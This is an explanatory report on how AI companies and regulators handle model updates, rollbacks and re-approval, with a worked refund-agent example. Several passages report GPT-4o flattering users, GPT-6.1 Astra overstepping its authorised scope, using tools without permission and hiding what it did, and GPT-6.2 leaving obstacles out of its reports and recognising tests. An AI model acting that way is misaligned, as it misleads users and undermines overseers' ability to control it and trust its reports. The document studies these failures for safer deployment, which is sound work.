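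| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The prompt change reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. They spent a day on the rollback itself to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

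A larger A/B test would probably have given the same misleading result with more statistical confidence, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Users' ratings had also become part of both the training and the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns against this and recommends evaluating a new version independently of the scores used to select it.

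It is harder to say how much weight OpenAI should have given the testers' unease. If a vague feeling could always stop a release, the company might never release anything. But it could have used their unease to decide what to measure next. For example, it could have shown the model the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared the answers.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try updates early in some cases. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It now promises to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

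### Anthropic's reports of 2025 and 2026

The faults in Anthropic's serving systems in August and September 2025 lasted longer than GPT-4o's sycophancy. The routing error began on 5 August, and Anthropic released a fix on 4 September. Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

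This kind of fault is hard to detect in an average. Suppose the wrong servers cut the success rate from 80% to 70%, but only for the 0.8% of requests that the error affected at first. The overall rate then falls by 0.08 percentage points, which takes nearly four million requests in each group to detect. Comparing the two kinds of server directly takes only about 290 requests on each. The average also understates the effect on some users, because the router tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

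Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a load balancing change made the routing error worse, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. It later developed evaluations that can better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

These checks would probably not have caught the faults of March and April 2026, because those faults were in the Claude Code program and two related products. They did not affect companies that used the models directly, as the refund agent does. Anthropic again found it hard to distinguish users' early complaints from ordinary variation.

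| Case | Tests before release | What the tests missed | Release to reversal or fix | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Offline evaluations, expert testers, an A/B test | Sycophancy, which no release test measured | About five days | Behaviour can block a launch; sycophancy tests; more notice |
| Serving faults, 2025 | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, canaries | Faults that affected only some requests, models or hardware | 8 to 30 days | More sensitive evaluations, run on live systems |
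| Claude Code, 2026 | Internal evaluations, code reviews, automated tests, staff use | A bug in resumed sessions, the effect of one prompt line, and users' preference for quality over speed | 4 to 34 days | Broad tests for every prompt change, gradual rollouts, more staff on the public version |

OpenAI probably noticed its fault sooner because the update changed the model's manner for everyone at once, while each of Anthropic's faults reached only some users. When changes overlap, a company can separate their effects more easily by applying each change to its own random share of sessions and recording which sessions received it. Engineers can then compare sessions with and without each change.

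The reduced reasoning effort in Claude Code was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged whether users cared more about quality or speed. Users' opinions were the right guide here, although they had misled OpenAI a year earlier. A programmer soon finds out whether the agent's code works, while someone given flattering advice may not discover for months that it was bad.

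Anthropic also tested whether its automated code review could have found the session bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the necessary code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The company also plans a soak period for any change that might make the model less capable, meaning the change will run for a while before wider release.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it told users about its work, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model used outside tools without asking permission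 and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on reporting (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The two changes may be related, since a more persistent agent has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. Beaumont calls OpenAI's decision a delay, while others call it a cancellation.

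OpenAI could withhold this update with fairly little disruption because GPT-6 Astra was already in service. Users missed an improvement but still had a working product. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but argued that such decisions need independent oversight. He added that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause.

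His warning matters for the version OpenAI did release, in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.1 had also failed on reporting. OpenAI does not seem to have published GPT-6.1's scores, so outsiders can't tell how much better the new version is. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

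A company can also choose who receives a new model first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer. Choosing trusted customers protects against misuse better than a random canary does, but it is worse for finding ordinary faults because these customers may use the model very differently from the general public.

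### Whether every update voids earlier evidence

A strict argument would require the shop to start its testing again after every update:

1. The evidence that version 7 is safe comes from observing version 7.
2. Version 8 is a different system.
3. A change to one part can affect behaviour anywhere, and nobody can reliably predict where.
4. Evidence about one system supports a claim about another only if there is good reason to think that they behave alike in the relevant way.
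5. Before new tests, nobody has such a reason.
6. The evidence about version 7 therefore counts for nothing in judging version 8 until the shop has repeated its tests.

The negative flips and Anthropic's word limit support the third premise, and the fourth is hard to dispute. The fifth is too strong. The monitor does not depend on the model, so if version 8 leaves it unchanged, the shop's tests of the refund limit still apply. Tests of what the model tends to do, such as whether it recognises a customer in danger, do not carry over so easily. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats deciding what carries over as a separate task, called assurance renewal, and warns that an update can achieve its purpose without preserving safety.

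*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges that each change may invalidate old evidence, and recommends a safety case that engineers keep up to date, partly by comparing each version with the one before. This takes much less work than starting again, but small losses can accumulate. If each update lowers performance by one percentage point and still passes its comparison, ten updates can lower it by ten points. The shop should therefore also compare every new version with one fixed early version.

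Frequent updates also limit how much anyone can learn from live traffic. If the shop changes the agent every two weeks, each version handles about 2,800 conversations. Even if none of them fails, the shop can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 930. OpenAI faces a similar problem during training, because training keeps changing the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as a long-term aim.

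The counterargument is that delay has victims too:

1. Version 7 has a known fault that harms customers every day.
2. Version 8 removes the fault.
3. Every day of testing therefore allows more harm.
4. New faults in version 8 are only a possibility, and a canary would limit the damage.
5. The shop should therefore release version 8 now.

The second premise needs its own test, since Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the hotfix. The fourth premise may also be wrong, because a new fault can be much worse than the known one, and a small canary may not reveal it. The shop can weigh the known fault against the possible new one the same way it compared a fast security patch with a tested one.

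The counterargument is much stronger for a narrow repair than for a general upgrade. OpenAI's GPT-4o update was meant to improve a working product, so waiting a week would have left users with the model they already had. The shop can often release the two kinds of change separately. Two people can check the corrected safety message in an hour and release it today, so that no customer is left in danger while the new model goes through its 29-day trial.

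### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback does not undo what the system has already done. If version 8 has paid 50 wrong refunds and sent 50 misleading emails, returning to version 7 does not recover the money or recall the emails. The shop needs a list of everything version 8 did, so that staff can correct the mistakes case by case. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tool software and policy with each action. Without these records, staff would have to search through every refund from that period.

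The new version may also have changed stored data. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) advises operators to roll back the complete configuration, including any data definitions and search indexes that the model depends on. Restoring an old copy of the shop's whole database would also delete genuine orders and payments made since the release, so it is safer to find and repair only the records that version 8 wrote.

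Users may have relied on a faulty update before it is withdrawn. Someone who left a job on the sycophantic model's advice would not get the job back when OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI realised only after this episode how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A company can at least tell affected users what went wrong, and may be able to compensate them. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits in April 2026, after its session bug had probably made some users reach their limits faster, but the reset could not make up for the time they had spent on bad code.

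People also get used to a new version's improvements. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. A rollback is therefore also an update, so the shop should rerun its offline tests on the old version with the current prompt and data. It should also practise the rollback before the canary begins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested both rollback and monitoring.

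If the fault is in the rented model, the shop can roll back only while the AI company still offers the old version. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them, because anyone may have kept a copy.

### What a deployer can demand

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that customers have no guarantee that the model behind a service stays the same, and that providers often change it without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers monitored commercial services and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. They asked some providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

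A shop has little bargaining power against a large AI company, but it can compare offers and ask for these terms in the contract:

- a pinned version, meaning an exact model that the company will not replace under the same name;
- notice of changes to default settings and serving machinery, with dates;
- an earliest retirement date for each version, and a period in which the old and new versions are both available;
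- a prompt report of any fault that affected the shop's requests, with the times;
- an explanation soon afterwards if the company has to make an emergency change without notice.

Pinning a model's weights does not by itself keep its answers from getting worse. In August 2025, Anthropic's customers received worse answers from Sonnet 4 although its weights had not changed. Pinning can also keep a customer on a version with a known weakness, so the customer needs to hear about security fixes even when it doesn't receive them automatically.

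The shop can work out how much notice it needs. If it takes two weeks to test a new model offline and adjust the prompt, 29 days to run the trial, and seven days to finish old conversations, the total is about seven weeks. If the first trial fails, another round of adjustments and testing takes six more weeks, so the shop should ask for at least three months.

The shop can also watch for unannounced changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that uses few tokens and relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two next words are almost equally probable. If the model always selects the more probable word, even a tiny change to the model can reverse the choice. The shop could send a few such prompts every day and compare the answers. A different pattern would show that something had changed, but not whether it mattered to customers, so the shop would then rerun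 its offline tests.

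## When a change needs new approval

No outside body has to approve the shop's refund agent or its updates. For medical software, cars and some other systems, the law requires approval or a formal assessment before use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US medical device rules are based on evaluating a device at one point in time and on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. An AI system may change every few weeks, so regulators need a rule for deciding when an updated system still counts as the one they approved.

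### Three tests for a change

A regulator could base the need for new approval on which part of the system changed, for example by requiring it for new model weights but not for new settings. Anyone can apply this test by comparing files. But the test would let a shop raise the limit on refunds its AI system can pay on its own from €100 to €1,000 without new approval, because that changes only one number in a settings file. It would also require approval for a retrained model that pays the same refunds as before.

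Another test measures how much the system's behaviour changed. Suppose an update needs approval if it alters more than 5% of the agent's answers. A friendlier tone would need approval because it alters every email, even though it affects no refunds. But the rule could miss an update that makes the agent ignore a tenth of all injury reports, since that might change only one conversation in 20,000. To avoid this, the regulator would have to count only the differences that matter, and somebody would have to list those beforehand.

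The regulator could instead ask whether the provider described the change in advance and had it assessed. This test fails in CERRE's hospital example, where recalibrating the surgical risk score can make the ward's alarms worse even if the score's maker declared the change. The test can also delay a useful restriction. Waymo would have had to wait for approval to keep its cars off roads at risk of flooding, unless it had foreseen the need.

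### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, decides whether a change needs new approval mainly by whether it was planned. A law of December 2022 lets the FDA authorise future changes together with the device, and the manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the December 2024 edition that August. According to the summary in Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the newer edition has the same three-part plan and six example devices.

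- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the manufacturer expects. It states whether software will make the change automatically, how often, and whether every device will receive it or only those at certain sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
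- The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, adds that it should also cover how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and they must stay within its intended use. Suitable changes include better accuracy after retraining on more data of the same kind, support for more cameras or scanners, and better performance for patients on whom there was previously little data. The FDA will also consider automatic changes, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them.

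A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission to the FDA. A manufacturer usually needs one too if it changes the plan itself or makes a planned change in a different way than the plan describes. In one example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients, as planned. It needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

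Baumhardt explains that if a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave that change out. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA may seize the device.

### An alarm for intensive care

Another example in the guidance is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms. The FDA doesn't specify figures, so suppose the original version detects 90% of real episodes and the plan allows a new version's detection rate to be at most two percentage points lower.

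1. The FDA authorises the device together with the plan.
2. The manufacturer collects more data in the way that the protocol prescribes, and retrains the model.
3. It tests the new version with the protocol's methods. False alarms must fall significantly, and the detection rate must stay within the margin.
4. The new version passes, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and documents the change.
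5. It releases the new version without a new submission.

If the new version detects exactly 90% of the test episodes, the manufacturer needs about 610 episodes to show with 95% confidence that its true detection rate is above 88%. The manufacturer always compares the new version with the original device, so ten updates in a row cannot each lose two points.

In a second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can also predict instability before it begins. To add prediction to the device's stated uses, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In both scenarios the manufacturer retrained the same model on more data, so a rule based on which part changed would give the same result for both.

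### How manufacturers use the plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found predetermined change control plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they called this a possible missed opportunity but did not identify what holds manufacturers back. For 72% of the plans, public documents covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates.

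Other researchers got different numbers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans, 15 of them in radiology, among 168 devices from 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them from 2025. That leaves at most 12 for all other years, including 2024, which contradicts the first paper's count of 15 for 2024 alone. The FDA's records may partly explain the discrepancy, because its public database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of the 34.

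None of these counts measures whether patients do better with an updated device. The radiology review also found that the public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or state how far performance must fall before the manufacturer retrains the model.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a real update made under a plan. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for recognising people with the disease and people without it. The researchers excluded from the test set any patient whose data they had used in training. They also checked that the update did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Because that check used the previous version and not the original, small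 losses in one subgroup could still add up over several updates.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also considers whether a change was foreseen, but it adds a test of the change's effects. The provider of a high-risk system first has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems an independent body takes part. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if both of these conditions hold:

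- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. However, CERRE points out that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a manufacturer (here, the provider) doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

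The European Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the recitals that explain the Act's articles, is stricter than Article 3(23). It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, while the article requires that the change does affect it. Only the article is binding, but a provider often can't tell whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the new version.

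As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn in service are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of a hospital alarm might document that the software may adjust its threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. A learned threshold of 0.85 would fall outside the exception.

CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment leaves fewer changes to assess later, but the provider has to show that the system complies across the whole range it covers. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

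### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Suppose the shop sells its refund agent to a furniture dealer, which uses it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments. That purpose is high-risk, so the dealer becomes the provider and has to carry out the conformity assessment, even if it only rewrote the prompt. The shop is no longer the provider of that copy, but it still has to give the dealer the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system.

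CERRE describes a harder case. A company gives all its employees a general AI assistant, and personnel staff start using it to summarise applicants' CVs and then to compare applicants, although nobody decided to deploy a high-risk system. If a few such comparisons made the company a provider, many ordinary employers would become providers without knowing it. But if they never counted, a company could avoid the Act by letting its staff do informally what it would otherwise have to assess.

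The European Commission had not settled such questions by the summer of 2026. Its May draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the obligations is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July. In June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

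### Changes by suppliers, and tests on real users

One of the most difficult cases in CERRE's report is that of a vendor replacing the general-purpose model inside its system for ranking job applicants. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the vendor anticipated in its initial assessment. The vendor may have written that it would use newer versions of the model, but it could not have assessed a model that did not yet exist.

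The AI company that made the new model may not know that anyone uses it to rank applicants. CERRE doubts that a company with many customers could monitor all their uses. The Act also does not appear to require someone who modifies a system to tell its original provider. But Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the suppliers will give.

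In a canary release, a vendor sends a share of real applications, such as a tenth, through a new version. This may count as research before release, which the Act exempts, or as use of a modified system without the required assessment. The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, but Article 60 separately allows them for high-risk systems, with a registered test plan, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor could therefore find it legally simpler to release the new version to everyone after offline tests, which would be less safe.

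CERRE proposes that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. The list would distinguish changes to the model, to the surrounding system, to safeguards and to human oversight. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. It also suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

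The report had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit if fewer updates counted as substantial. But the proposal for periodic reassessment would give them more work, and it addresses a real weakness.

### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs how manufacturers update the software in their cars. It applies in the EU, Japan and other places that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals. The United States does not take part in that system. Separate UN rules from 2026 set out how well automated driving systems must perform.

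An approval authority first examines the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking, recording and releasing updates. If they are adequate, it issues a certificate that is valid for at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer then has to assess and record whether the update:

- affects any system that is part of the vehicle's approval;
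- adds, alters or enables functions that were not present or enabled when the authority approved the vehicle;
- affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

If an update takes an approved system in a car beyond its approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval. The manufacturer can release other updates under its own procedures. Approved software has an identification number for each regulation it falls under. The manufacturer changes this number whenever an update leads to an extended or new approval, so an inspector can check whether a car's software matches its approval. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must be able to restore the earlier version or reach a safe state.

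Like the FDA, the authority here approves a procedure in advance. But the FDA also authorises a list of particular changes, while Regulation 156 lets the manufacturer make the first judgement about each update. That judgement can be difficult, because engineers assessing a release like Waymo's of August 2025 could have recorded its effect on school bus stops only if they had thought of it.

### California's rule on modified frontier models

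California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but no approval. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, or a version of an existing one that they have substantially modified, they must publish a transparency report. The report states the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a few other basic facts.

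Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their published safety frameworks. They can include all this in a system card, the document AI companies often publish with a new model.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. A company could set its threshold high, although anyone can read the framework and criticise it. The disclosure duty covers only models that the developer makes available to others. For models used internally, large developers send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to a state office, normally every three months.

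OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came before this law. A similar update to a frontier model today would require a report only if it was substantial under the developer's own criteria. Even then, the risk summaries would cover catastrophes and probably wouldn't mention flattery.

### Four changes under four sets of rules

The table applies each set of rules to a system it covers, such as a medical device in the FDA's column and a car under Regulation 156.

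| Change | FDA | EU AI Act | Regulation 156 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt | New submission if the effect could be significant and the plan doesn't cover it | New assessment if unforeseen and it affects compliance or purpose | The manufacturer assesses the effect | Probably nothing, because the model is the same |
| A supplier's model swap | New submission unless the plan covers the swap and the new model passes its tests | Depends on what the initial assessment foresaw | Extended approval is likely if the model helps to drive | The supplier reports a new model, or one that it considers substantially modified |
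| A narrowed operating limit | Possibly a new submission, because improvements can count as significant | Unclear if nobody foresaw it | The manufacturer assesses the effect | Nothing |
| Learning in service | Possible within boundaries that the plan sets | No new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance | Unclear, because the rules are written for separate updates | Unclear, because there may be no separate new version |

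The results for a narrowed limit are the most worrying, because an emergency restriction is useful only if it takes effect quickly. A provider can avoid most of the delay by listing narrower limits in its first application as changes it may make at any time. The regulator should still review that list, since a narrower limit is not always safer. If a hospital alarm stops monitoring children because it is less accurate for them, they may be left with no alarm.

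Changing a prompt can matter as much as changing a model. Regulation 156 handles this well because its definition of a software update includes changes to configuration. SB 53 gives the public information about a few very capable models and was not meant to control what a shop tells its agent to do.

None of these rules requires the shop to get approval for a new version of its refund agent. But it can borrow from them for a change plan of its own:

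- Any staff member on duty may narrow a limit immediately. A manager reviews the change on the next working day.
- The returns manager approves a new prompt after offline tests and a second person's review.
- A new model has to pass the full trial, with version 7 as the fixed baseline.
- The photograph check may adjust its own threshold within a range that the shop has tested. If it reaches the edge of the range, it stops learning and alerts an engineer.
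- The head of operations must approve any change that raises a limit, adds a tool or gives the agent a new purpose, however good the test results are.

### Advance approval for general-purpose models

People disagree about whether a regulator could approve changes to general-purpose models in advance. The case for doing so begins with how quickly these models change. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that one-off validation does not suit systems that keep changing, and that advance plans let manufacturers use real-world data to improve them. If a regulator had to review every new version from scratch, people would keep using older versions with known faults. The regulator could instead approve the developer's testing procedure and the results each new version must achieve.

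Critics can reply that such a plan works only if someone can list the changes. The FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes, but a new general-purpose model may differ from the old one in thousands of ways that nobody chose. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a new version with. An AI agent may also start doing high-risk work on its own initiative as part of a larger task.

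A new ability is harder to hold back for review in a general-purpose model than in the intensive care alarm. When the alarm's software unexpectedly became able to predict instability, the manufacturer could leave that ability unused until the FDA had reviewed it, because the device could only sound an alarm. If a chat model unexpectedly becomes better at finding security flaws, anyone who can send it messages can use that ability, whatever the developer says the model is for.

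I think advance approval can work for a narrow system that uses a general-purpose model. The refund agent has one job and three tools, and the monitor enforces its limits whichever model is in use. A plan could allow any replacement model that passes a fixed set of tests, including invented injury reports. The tests would miss some faults, but the monitor would limit the damage. Fibresolve's update followed similar logic, because the diagnostic task and the targets stayed the same.

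A regulator could at most approve some updates to the general-purpose model itself in advance. It might allow any update that keeps the model below a stated score on tests of dangerous abilities, and review the rest individually. This would cover only dangers that have a test, and it would depend on models not behaving differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The existing plans offer little guidance because they cover medical devices with narrow tasks, many of them in radiology.
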